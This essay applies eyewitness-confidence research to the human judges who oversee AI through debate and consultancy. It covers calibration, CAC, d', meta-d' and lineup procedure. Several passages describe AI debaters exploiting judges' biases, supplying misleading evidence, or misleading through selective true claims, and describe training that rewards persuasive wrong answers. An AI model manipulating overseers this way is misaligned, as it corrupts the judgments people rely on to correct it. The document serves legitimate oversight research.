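# What eyewitness science implies for human judges in scalable oversight

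## Eyewitnesses and people who judge AI outputs

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people correctly supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In most of these methods, a human judge decides whether an AI system's output is correct or good. Judges often also say how confident they are, and developers could use this to decide how much weight to give each judgment. Doing so makes sense only if confident judges are right more often than hesitant ones.

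Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1970s. They ask how far to rely on a witness to a crime who later picks a face from a set of photographs and is certain of the choice. DNA testing has exonerated more than 375 convicted people in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 70% of those convictions, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), published for use in American courts.

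### How human judgments train and test AI models

A language model learns first from a large body of text and then from people's judgments of what it writes. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well according to the second. Developers also have people grade a sample of a finished model's outputs to measure its quality.

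Judges' random mistakes do limited damage because other judgments outweigh them, but mistakes that most judges share are worse because the model learns them. If people tend to prefer a wrong answer that reads well, training rewards wrong answers that read well. Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that this can happen without any intention to deceive, because a system trained on human data might have no standard of truth other than what people say is best. They gave several reasons to expect poor answers from people. People have biases and tend to rely on quick rules of thumb. They also lack specialist knowledge. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more computation than a person can manage. Sometimes the right answer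 depends on a community's customs, which an outsider may not know.

All of this gets harder when the model knows more than the judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Such a judge can be right about everything visible on the page and still be wrong about the code. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) ran oversight experiments on a less extreme case, an AI system that people know is usually but not always right. The judge has good grounds for trusting the system in general but little to go on when looking for the exceptions. Recchia and colleagues concluded that giving judges in this position any meaningful help is not trivial.

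### Debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight methods try to turn a hard question into easier ones that people can judge reliably. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing where to go on holiday, with one system proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the exchange, because the Alaska system has already raised the passport problem.

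Each debater wins by convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. Proponents of debate hope this makes telling the truth the best strategy. If it does, a judge can reach correct answers that he or she could not have found alone.

In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues unopposed for one answer, and a judge decides whether to accept it. Experimenters assign the answer, usually a wrong one in half of the cases, so that the judge cannot rely on simply agreeing. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to everyday use of a chatbot. Researchers compare both versions with debate to test whether adding an opposing debater helps judges do better.

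None of these methods works without a competent judge. Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. In their view, a strong judge who has a bias will give it up when a debater points it out, and so reach better answers. If the judge is weak and accepts misleading evidence that fits what he or she already believes, the debaters learn to supply it. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this an intuition, listed ways it could be wrong, and said that nobody knew whether people are above the threshold.

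Irving and Askell's own informal trials had mixed results. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, with one of the two lying. The layperson misunderstood the question and so believed the liar, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding or correct it. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. They did not offer these sessions as data, but the questionnaire for the later debate asked readers how confident they were before and after reading it, so the idea of recording judges' confidence dates back to the original proposal to study judges.

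### What happens at a police lineup

A lineup tests a witness's memory of a face. The suspect is the person the police think may have committed the crime, and the culprit is the person who did. The police are trying to find out whether they are the same person. In the United States the witness normally sees six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. British lineups commonly have nine faces. Some police forces show all the photographs together and others show them one at a time.

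Fillers protect an innocent suspect from guesswork. A witness who remembers nothing and picks one of six photographs at random will pick the suspect one time in six. The other five times, the witness picks a filler, and the police know the choice is wrong. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, compare a lineup containing only suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer, because any choice would incriminate somebody. The same weakness affects the showup, in which officers show the witness a single person, usually near the scene and soon after the crime. The witness may well infer that the police think they have caught the culprit.

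A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or pick nobody. What each response is worth depends on whether the culprit is in the lineup, which gives the six outcomes that *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* lays out:

| The witness picks | Culprit present (suspect guilty) | Culprit absent (suspect innocent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The suspect | Correct identification | False identification of an innocent person |
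| A filler | Known error | Known error |
| Nobody | Missed culprit | Correct rejection |

In laboratory studies, researchers stage a crime or show a video of one, then randomly assign witnesses to a lineup with or without the culprit. The researchers therefore know whether a witness who picks the suspect is correct. When a real witness picks the suspect, the police need further evidence to tell a correct identification from a false one.

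The witness's confidence is one candidate. After the witness makes a choice, the officer asks how sure they are and records the answer, in the witness's own words or as a percentage. The National Policing Institute, a research organisation, surveyed American police agencies in 2020 and received 187 replies, a response rate of about 22%. Of the agencies that use photo lineups, 84% said they collect confidence statements. More than half of respondents were unaware of recent evidence that a witness's initial confidence strongly predicts accuracy.

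The case of Uriah Courtney, recounted in the National Academies guide, has all of these elements. A man assaulted a teenager in California, and a passing driver also saw the attacker's face. Both described a man with a goatee. The police put Courtney's photograph in a lineup where only two of the five fillers had facial hair, and the officer who ran it knew which photograph showed the suspect. Both witnesses picked Courtney. The victim said at the time that his photograph was the "most similar", but that she was not sure and was 60% confident. At trial she said she was sure and would never forget his face. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA from the victim's clothing excluded him and led to another man, who lived near the scene. A jury that gave weight to her initial 60% confidence might have reached a different verdict from one that heard only her certainty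 at trial.

### What the authorities control and what they do not

In *Applied Eyewitness-Testimony Research*, the psychologist Gary Wells (1978) introduced the field's basic division of causes into system variables, which the authorities can control, and estimator variables, which they cannot. Whether the officer running the lineup knows who the suspect is counts as a system variable, because a police force can assign a different officer. The lighting at the scene is an estimator variable, because the police cannot change it after the event. Wells thought research on system variables was more useful because it can prevent errors, while research on estimator variables can only help a court decide how much to discount testimony afterwards.

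The distinction applies fairly easily to AI oversight, although this extrapolates from police work. Whether a judge hears one argument or two opposing ones is a system variable, because the developer designs the procedure. How far a question lies beyond the judge's knowledge is an estimator variable whenever the developer needs that question answered and has no better-informed judge.

The boundary falls in a slightly different place for people who judge AI outputs, though. The police have to rely on whoever saw the crime, however poor their memory, but developers can choose their judges, train them, and stop using the ones who do badly. Irving and Askell gave this freedom as one of their reasons for optimism, because most social scientists try to describe people as they are, whereas alignment researchers try to get the best judgments they can from people.

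Researchers traditionally treated confidence as an estimator variable, a property of the witness, but the National Academies guide notes that system variables influence it in predictable ways. Courtney's case suggests how much can change between a first statement and a trial. System variables may also make confidence more informative. Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's first statement of confidence is a good guide to accuracy when the police run the lineup under five conditions they call pristine. If they are right about witnesses, it is worth asking whether the way a developer questions judges similarly affects how well the judges' confidence predicts their accuracy.

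### Why compare them

Irving and Askell's 2019 paper was an appeal to social scientists. No AI system could then hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed experiments in which two people would debate and a third would judge. AI systems can now do the debating, but most of the paper's questions are about the judge, and improving the models does not answer them. As Irving and Askell wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They asked how skilled people are by default, whether one can tell good judges from bad ones, whether skill in one domain carries over to another, and whether training helps.

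AISI credits their paper as an inspiration for the cognitive science agenda of its Alignment Project, which funds outside research. The agenda aims to map the biases and limits of human supervision and reduce the harm they do. AISI assumes that the model knows more about the task than its human raters do, and that someone could in principle establish the quality of its outputs. It asks how to design the whole process so that imperfect judgments still produce a good model. One specific question is whether training would improve if developers weighted judgments by the raters' confidence.

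Weighting judges' votes by confidence helps when more confident judges tend to be more accurate, but it does harm when the arguments that mislead people also make them feel sure. Suppose six judges hesitantly favour the right answer and four confidently favour the wrong one. With equal votes, the right answer wins by six to four. If a confident vote counts double, the wrong answer wins by eight to six.

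Eyewitness researchers have studied this difficulty for decades, but there appears to be no published work that applies their findings directly to the oversight of AI. The nearest is probably *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), which concerns lineups whose suspect was found by a face-recognition search of a large photo collection. The software's top match may be an innocent person who looks very like the culprit. The paper is about police procedure, though its witnesses are in a sense checking an AI system's output. They do so by comparing a face with a memory, whereas a judge in a debate has the material on the screen and has to work out whether it is true. Findings about witnesses are therefore only hypotheses about judges until someone tests them.

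The comparison has to show when a judge's confidence indicates that the judgment is accurate and, where it does not, whether a better procedure or a better choice of judges can make it do so.

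## How to measure whether confidence tracks accuracy

Eyewitness researchers have changed how they measure the link between confidence and accuracy twice since the 1970s. They first thought a witness's confidence was nearly worthless as evidence, but many now think that a first statement of confidence from a properly run lineup is a good guide to accuracy. Much of this change in opinion came from analysing the same kind of data differently, so anyone who records the confidence of people judging AI outputs needs to know what each measure can and cannot show.

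### Correlation

The early studies used the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship. Researchers scored each witness's decision as 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated the scores with the confidence ratings. When one of the two quantities has only two values, the formula reduces to

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p))

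Here M₁ is the average confidence of the people who were right, M₀ is the average confidence of those who were wrong, s is the standard deviation (the spread) of all the confidence ratings, and p is the share of correct decisions. The correlation therefore measures how much more confident people were, on average, when they were right.

In the studies of the 1970s, the correlation (r) between confidence and accuracy mostly fell between 0 and 0.20. According to Wixted and Wells, a 1995 review by Sporer and colleagues found a higher correlation, about 0.41, when it counted only "choosers", the witnesses who picked somebody. This is a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions, but later papers kept citing the review as evidence of a weak relationship. Courts took the same view. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court cited a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" and advised trial judges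 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

But a court knows how confident the witness was and wants to know how likely the witness is to be right. A juror can't work out from a correlation of 0.4 how often witnesses who say they are 90% sure are correct.

### Calibration

A calibration curve does answer that. For each level of confidence c,

accuracy at c = correct judgments made with confidence c ÷ all judgments made with confidence c

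Researchers plot accuracy at each confidence level against confidence. If people are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. For lineups, picking a guilty suspect counts as correct, and picking a filler counts as an error.

Brewer and Wells's large 2006 lineup experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. Among witnesses who picked someone from the lineup, those who gave a confidence of 0–20% were right 26.6% of the time, and those who gave 90–100% were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 for one culprit and 0.36 for the other.

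*Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* (2026) uses three statistics to summarise calibration curves. The calibration index is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. Over/underconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, so its sign shows the direction of the error. The adjusted normalised discrimination index measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, which calibration alone does not. Someone who gives 75% to every judgment and is right three times out of four is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help in deciding which judgments to recheck.

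### How perfect calibration can give a low correlation

Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that r can be low even when people are perfectly calibrated. The proof is short. Let C be the stated confidence, written as a proportion, and let A be 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Perfect calibration means that A averages exactly C at every level of confidence. Any difference between A and C is then chance variation unrelated to C, so the covariance of A and C equals the variance of C. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

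r = Var(C) ÷ (SD(C) × SD(A)) = SD(C) ÷ SD(A)

Under perfect calibration, in other words, the correlation is just the spread of confidence divided by the spread of accuracy.

Suppose a judge is 70% confident in half of her judgments and 80% confident in the other half, and is right exactly that often. Her overall accuracy is 75%. The standard deviation of her confidence is 0.05 and that of her accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433, so the correlation between them, r, is about 0.12. A second judge is 50% confident in half of his judgments and 100% confident in the other half, and is right exactly that often. His overall accuracy is also 75%, but the standard deviation of his confidence is 0.25, so r is about 0.58.

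Both judges know precisely how reliable they are. The second judge's confidence is more useful because it shows which half of his judgments need no check, and this is why his r is higher. The first judge's r of 0.12 does not mean that her percentages are meaningless.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy (r) depends on how varied the cases are. If every witness watches the same video under the same conditions, their memories will be of similar quality and their confidence may not vary much, which can lower r. Lindsay, Read and Sharma (1998), in *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification*, found a substantial correlation when they varied the viewing conditions widely. A developer who tests judges only on questions of similar difficulty could get a low correlation for the same reason, though this extrapolates from witnesses to judges.

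*Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) compared the two measures across many studies and found only a weak relationship between them. Calibration analysis also doesn't always produce favorable results for witnesses. In the paper, people who tried to identify a voice were overconfident even when the task was easy, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

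The data from Juslin, Olsson and Winman's own experiment also show how much depends on what exactly is being correlated. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) estimated these figures from the published graphs:

| Middle of confidence group | Share correct | Number of judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 23% | 25 |
| 35% | 51% | 39 |
| 55% | 53% | 53 |
| 75% | 76% | 70 |
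| 95% | 89% | 88 |

The correlation between the five confidence levels and the five accuracy figures is 0.98. The correlation across the 275 individual judgments, with each placed at the middle of its group, is about 0.43. Both numbers are correct. They differ because averaging removes the chance variation in individual judgments, since one judgment made with 75% confidence can only be right or wrong. The groups are also small, so the 23% in the top row has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 40%.

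### The confidence-accuracy characteristic

Calibration curves were the leading method until the mid-2010s, according to *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025). They don't quite fit a court's question, because they count filler picks as errors, and only identifications of suspects reach a court.

In 2015 the psychologist Laura Mickes introduced the confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC), which leaves the fillers out. For each level of confidence c,

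suspect-identification accuracy at c = correct suspect identifications at c ÷ all suspect identifications at c

The denominator includes both guilty and innocent suspects. The CAC gives the probability that a suspect is guilty, given that a witness picked that suspect with confidence c.

Nobody in a laboratory culprit-absent lineup is really under suspicion, so researchers need a way to count picks of an innocent suspect. Some name one of the faces as the innocent suspect in advance. Others divide the number of picks from culprit-absent lineups by the number of faces, as *Improving face identification of mask-wearing individuals* does with lineups of six. Wixted and Wells give an example with lineups of eight, in which witnesses make 80 confident, correct picks from culprit-present lineups and 80 confident picks from culprit-absent lineups. On the usual calibration formula, accuracy is 80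 out of 160, or 50%. For the CAC, the 80 wrong picks are divided by eight to give an estimated 10 picks of an innocent suspect, so accuracy is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

The witnesses' choices are the same in both calculations. Accuracy rises because 70 of the 80 errors fall on fillers, so a high CAC partly reflects the lineup as well as the witness's self-knowledge. It also depends on the fillers being plausible. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* therefore divides the wrong picks by the lineup's functional size, an estimate of how many faces are plausible alternatives, which was 3.61 for one of its lineups and 4.74 for the other. If the functional size in the example above were four, the 80 wrong picks would count as 20 and accuracy would fall to 80%.

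Wixted and Wells also made up data for 30 choosers to compare all three measures. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.36. Under the calibration formula, accuracy is 33% at the lowest confidence rating and 80% at the highest. Excluding the eight people who picked fillers raises these figures to 50% and 100%, although the 100% is based on four people. The correlation also rises, but only slightly, to 0.39.

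They then tried the method on real data from Sporer's review. Raw data survived for only three of its 30 experiments, with an average correlation of 0.37. There, suspect identifications were right 61% of the time when made with the lowest confidence and 97% of the time when made with the highest. The culprit was present in about half of the lineups in two of the experiments and in two thirds in the third, so witnesses choosing at random would have been right between 50% and 67% of the time, about as often as the least confident witnesses.

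Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) concluded that the older measures had misled the field about how much weight confidence deserves. That seems fair for the courts' purposes. But the correlation and the calibration curve were valid measures of other things, and the CAC gives more favourable results partly because it is an easier test.

When a debate judge must choose between two answers, there are no fillers to leave out, so the CAC and the calibration curve have the same formula. The debate also lacks the extra accuracy that fillers provide in a lineup.

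### Base rates

The accuracy in a CAC holds only for the mix of cases in the study. Most laboratory studies put the culprit in half of the lineups. Police forces don't know how many of their own lineups contain the culprit, but a statistical model fitted to 348 real lineups in Houston gave an estimate of 35%. A lower base rate makes a pick of the suspect less trustworthy, even if the witnesses' memories are just as good.

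Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let b be the base rate, h the rate at which witnesses pick a guilty suspect, and f the rate at which they pick an innocent one. Then

probability that a picked suspect is guilty = hb ÷ (hb + f(1 − b))

For witnesses with moderate confidence in one experiment, Wixted and Wells used h = 72.3% and f = 10.6%. If such a witness picks a suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 87.2% at a base rate of 50%, but only 74.5% at a base rate of 30%.

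The same arithmetic applies to people who check AI outputs for flaws. Suppose a developer tests a judge on 4,000 outputs, half of them flawed. The judge says "this output is flawed" with high confidence about 970 of the flawed outputs and 30 of the sound ones, and so is right in 97% of these verdicts. The rates are 48.5% for flawed outputs and 1.5% for sound ones. If the judge keeps to those rates when flaws are rarer, the results for 4,000 outputs are:

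| Share of outputs that are flawed | Confident "flawed" verdicts that are right | Confident "flawed" verdicts that are wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 970 | 30 | 97% |
| 20% | 388 | 48 | 89% |
| 5% | 97 | 57 | 63% |

A judge who was well calibrated in the test is now badly overconfident, without having become any worse at the task.

The calculation assumes the judge's behaviour stays the same, but it may change. A judge who rarely sees a flaw might read less carefully or want stronger evidence before calling an output flawed. The flaws may also be subtler in real use than in a test. A developer would have to measure h and f again under realistic conditions to find out.

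Wixted and Wells treat the base rate as a system variable, since police can raise it by requiring some evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup. More than a third of the American investigators in one survey thought they needed no evidence. A developer could likewise raise the base rate of flawed outputs by sending judges only outputs that an automatic check has marked as suspicious. The judges' confident "flawed" verdicts would then be right more often if h and f did not change, but nobody would look at the flaws that the check had missed.

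### Discrimination and metacognitive sensitivity

The share of correct verdicts also depends on how readily a judge says "flawed", which reflects habit or instructions more than skill. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. *Eyewitness Identification and the Accuracy of the Criminal Justice System* (Clark et al., 2015) applies the theory to witnesses. Guilty suspects tend to match a witness's memory better than innocent ones, but the two groups overlap. The witness picks a suspect whose match exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer innocent suspects are picked but more guilty ones are missed, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither change affects discrimination, which depends only on how much the groups overlap.

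The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who flags 69% of flawed outputs and 31% of sound ones has a d′ of 1, and so does a judge who flags 84% of flawed outputs and 50% of sound ones. The second judge catches more flaws and raises more false alarms, but is no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

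For decades eyewitness researchers compared lineup procedures by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. Clark and his co-authors object that this ratio rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling guilty from innocent. The two judges above have ratios of 2.2 and 1.7. A third who flags 16% of flawed outputs and 2.3% of sound ones has a ratio of 7 but the same d′ of 1. Clark and his co-authors therefore prefer d′ or a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A larger area under the curve means better discrimination.

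Metacognitive sensitivity, which nothing above measures, is a judge's ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. One measure of it is meta-d′, which has no simple formula like the one for d′, so a computer program estimates it. The program takes the judge's confidence ratings, grouped by verdict and by whether the verdict was right, and finds the imaginary judge whose ratings would match them best. This imaginary judge has the same tendency to say "flawed" as the real one and uses the available evidence perfectly when rating confidence. The real judge's meta-d′ is the imaginary judge's d′.

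Meta-d′ tends to be higher for people who are better at the task itself, because their evidence is clearer. Researchers therefore divide it by d′:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

A judge with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5. This judge's verdicts are good, but the confidence ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1. The M-ratio measures how much of the information behind the verdicts also reaches the confidence ratings. By design, it does not depend on how high the ratings are overall, so a judge who adds ten points to every rating keeps the same M-ratio but becomes overconfident.

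Both d′ and meta-d′ use rates calculated separately for flawed and sound outputs, so a change in the base rate of flaws doesn't alter them as long as the judge's behaviour stays the same. Both need many judgments from each person, which is a drawback with witnesses, who usually see one lineup for one crime. A developer can ask a judge for hundreds of verdicts.

### A proposal for scoring debate judges

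A proposal on an online forum would apply d′ and meta-d′ to debate. Judges would rate the truth of each claim the debaters make, then pick a winner, stating their confidence in each rating and in their choice of winner. One debater would be an ordinary model. The other would have additional training on data from psychology experiments and be free to use persuasive framing. A third model would flag claims likely to exploit human biases. The hit rate would be the share of true claims that a judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of false claims that the judge accepts.

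With this design, a debate with 20 claims would yield 20 judgments instead of one and would show where a judge went wrong. The design has not yet been tried, and its author is unsure how much such measurements would contribute to alignment. No data from debate judges support its suggested thresholds for the M-ratio, which are about 0.8 for good and below 0.5 for poor. It also describes a high M-ratio as good calibration, although an overconfident judge can have a high M-ratio.

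The proposal's table for converting d′ into a percentage of correct answers also needs correcting. It equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%. The right figures depend on the task. In a yes/no task, the person sees one item at a time and says, for example, whether a claim is true. In a two-way choice, the person sees a true and a false item together and picks the true one, which is easier because he or she can compare them. If Φ is the function that reverses z, an unbiased person is right with a probability of Φ(d′/2) in the first task and Φ(d′/√2) in the second:

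| d′ | Correct in yes/no judgments | Correct in two-way choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

The proposal's 75% for a d′ of 1 is close to the figure for a two-way choice, while its 84% for a d′ of 2 is the figure for yes/no judgments. Its table therefore shows a gain of nine percentage points, when the gain is about 15 or 16 in either task. The middle column applies to ratings of single claims, because these are yes/no judgments.

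A debater can mislead a judge using only true claims, by leaving out facts that weaken their case. The judge could rate every claim correctly and still pick the wrong winner, so a high d′ for individual claims wouldn't guarantee good verdicts on debates.

### Choosing a measure for an oversight decision

All of these measures require knowing which judgments were right. Researchers who study real police work often don't know this and have to use a substitute. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) used the strength of the other evidence against each suspect. Its correlation, calibration and CAC analyses all indicated that confidence was informative, though accuracy didn't rise between moderately high and very high confidence. A developer can give judges some outputs whose quality is already known, but has to assume that judges treat the other outputs the same way.

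To decide whether to accept a particular verdict or have someone recheck it, the developer needs to know what share of verdicts given with the same confidence are correct. The CAC measures this share, but the developer has to adjust it to the base rate in actual use. Analysing "flawed" and "sound" verdicts separately would be sensible, because in the experiment by Brewer and Wells confidence was a noticeably weaker guide to accuracy among witnesses who picked nobody than among those who picked somebody.

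If a program will use the judges' percentages as probabilities, calibration matters most. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct. If verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the program can treat 90% as 70%. It can't make a similar correction for a judge who is equally confident when right and when wrong.

d′ or an ROC curve can show which of two procedures, such as debate and consultancy, better helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones. *Lineup fairness* similarly uses ROC curves to compare ways of choosing fillers, and a CAC to decide how far to trust a witness's identification. A procedure could raise d′ without making judges' confidence more informative, so a developer who intends to use the confidence ratings should also compare M-ratios.

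d′ and M-ratio are also useful for choosing judges. A judge with a high d′ and a low M-ratio gives good verdicts, but the developer shouldn't give those verdicts more weight when the judge feels sure. The plain correlation between confidence and accuracy is mainly useful for comparison with older studies, and only if the cases were about equally varied.

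## When an eyewitness's confidence can be trusted

The best-known case for trusting eyewitnesses' confidence comes from the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells. In 2017 they argued that confidence is a good guide to accuracy when police test an adult witness's memory for the first time and run the lineup properly. Under those conditions, they wrote, highly confident identifications of a suspect are "remarkably accurate".

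This claim covers only the confidence a witness expresses immediately after choosing from the lineup, so it doesn't support trusting certainty expressed in court months later. Hesitation is a reason to doubt an identification however the police ran the lineup, but confidence is good evidence that the witness is right only if they ran it well.

Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton followed the same course as the victim's identification of Uriah Courtney. Thompson, a rape victim, studied a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked Cotton's and said, "I think this is the guy." At the 1985 trial, she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence exonerated him. Wixted and Wells blame the legal system rather than Thompson for relying on her later confidence and disregarding her earlier doubt.

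### The five pristine conditions

The five conditions come from recommendations that Wells and five colleagues published for the American Psychology-Law Society in 1998. They compared a lineup to an experiment in which the police's hypothesis is that the suspect is the culprit, and the witness's choice is the data. A badly designed experiment can seem to confirm a false hypothesis, and each condition removes one way for this to happen.

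A lineup should contain only one suspect, along with at least five fillers who are known to be innocent, so that the police can recognise many wrong guesses as errors. Thompson made her hesitant choice from a lineup that consisted entirely of suspects and did not include the real culprit, so any choice would have been wrong and the police would not have recognised the error. If the police have several suspects, each one needs a separate lineup.

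The suspect should not stand out in the lineup. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, the fillers offer little protection to an innocent suspect. Researchers test for this with mock witnesses, people who did not see the crime and know only the description. In a fair lineup of six, they should pick the suspect about one time in six. The problem is harder to spot when the police found the suspect through a likeness. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he resembled a sketch an artist had made with the victim's help, so he also resembled her memory of the attacker. He spent 29 years in prison for a crime he did not commit. In such cases, Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch.

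The police should warn the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Witnesses tend to assume their task is to find the culprit, and may settle for the face that looks most like him. Quinlivan and colleagues (2012) found that the warning lost most of its effect if somebody had earlier led witnesses to expect the culprit in the lineup. Those witnesses made more mistaken picks when the culprit was absent, and were more confident in them. An officer might create this expectation when phoning to invite the witness to the station, before any official procedure begins. Wixted and Wells know of no workable remedy for this problem.

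Testing should be double-blind, because an officer who knows which person is the suspect can steer the witness without meaning to. If a small police force has no second officer available, a laptop can show the photographs in random order, with the screen out of the officer's view. Double-blind testing also protects the record. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry (2014), people playing the officer recorded every pick when they did not know who the suspect was, while those who knew often left out picks of fillers.

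Finally, the officer should ask how confident the witness is at the time of the choice, before the witness can learn whether it was right. Later information can raise a witness's confidence and even change their memory of having been unsure. The US Supreme Court told courts in 1977 to consider how certain a witness was at the time of the identification, but courts still routinely let witnesses state their confidence at trial.

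Many police forces adopted these practices only recently, if at all. As late as 2001, no American jurisdiction used double-blind lineups.

### Why confidence should track accuracy

Wixted and Wells use signal detection theory to explain the link between confidence and accuracy. The more closely a face matches the witness's memory, the more confident the witness is. Since the culprit's face created the memory, other faces will rarely match it very closely.

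In their example, 37% of witnesses who see a lineup with the culprit pick him with high confidence, while only 2% of those who see a lineup without him pick an innocent person with high confidence. If the two kinds of lineup are equally common, 37 of every 39 confident picks (95%) are right. At low confidence the rates are 13% and 9%, so only 59% of the picks are right.

An eyewitness's confidence can be trusted only if it depends on how well the face matches the witness's memory. A witness who hears that somebody else picked the same man has a new reason to feel sure, but no better memory. Testing a witness repeatedly with the same suspect has a similar effect, because the face becomes familiar from the earlier tests. For the confidence of people who judge AI outputs to be trusted, it would have to depend mainly on good evidence that the output is correct. The eyewitness experiments cannot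 show whether it does.

### The laboratory results

To test their claim, Wixted and Wells reanalysed 20 laboratory studies of adults. Participants typically watched a video of a staged crime and then saw a lineup that the researchers had designed to be fair. They gave a confidence rating within five minutes of choosing. Fifteen of the studies used a scale from 0 to 100%, which allowed Wixted and Wells to average the results:

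| Stated confidence | Average accuracy of suspect identifications | Range across the studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 63.7% | 37.5–83.3% |
| 90–100% | 97.1% | 94.2–99.7% |

Random picking would usually have given about 50% accuracy, so the least confident witnesses did only somewhat better than chance. The most confident witnesses did well in every study, even though viewing time, the wait before the lineup and other conditions varied between studies.

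These are CAC figures, so they leave out picks of fillers. Many of the original papers reported only calibration curves, so Wixted and Wells had to convert the numbers. If a is the published accuracy at some level of confidence and n is the number of faces in the lineup, then

odds = a ÷ (1 − a)

suspect-identification accuracy = odds ÷ (odds + 1/n)

A published accuracy of 85% gives odds of 5.67. With eight faces, the converted accuracy is 98%.

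The conversion assumes that an innocent suspect attracts no more picks than any other innocent face. Most of the papers did not report how often witnesses picked each face, so Wixted and Wells could not check this study by study and instead relied on chance differences cancelling out across many studies. They also plotted the average calibration curve, counting picks of fillers as errors, and found that confidence and accuracy matched almost perfectly. That result is more relevant to debate judges, who have no fillers to pick.

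In both Brewer and Wells's experiment and the older correlational studies, confidence was a much weaker guide to accuracy when a witness picked nobody. Picking nobody is still evidence that the suspect is innocent, as is picking a filler, because witnesses do both more often when the culprit is absent. Clark and Wells (2008) estimated that when one witness picked the suspect and two others picked a filler or nobody, the combined evidence usually pointed towards innocence. Yet in a 2012 survey, 37% of American police agencies said they did not write a report of a lineup if the witness did not identify the suspect.

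### Estimating accuracy in real police lineups

Wixted and colleagues (2016) estimated how accurate witnesses were without knowing who was guilty, using the 348 six-photo lineups that the Houston Police Department's robbery division ran in 2013. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the investigators did not know which photo showed the suspect. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence on a three-point scale. To check that the lineups were fair, the researchers showed 30 of the lineups to mock witnesses, who picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

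Accuracy can be estimated from how often witnesses pick fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. Highly confident witnesses picked a suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should be picked about as often as each of the five fillers, so the 17 filler picks suggest about 17 ÷ 5, or roughly three, picks of innocent suspects. That leaves about 69 correct identifications out of 72, or 96%. A full signal detection model estimated accuracy at about 97% for high confidence and about 50% for low confidence.

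An earlier study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, gave a similar result. Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri (2006) recorded "jump-out" identifications, which witnesses made quickly and with absolute certainty. In lineups where the suspect was a stranger, 25 of the 26 jump-out identifications were of the suspect. Guessing would have produced about four. But nobody tested those lineups for fairness.

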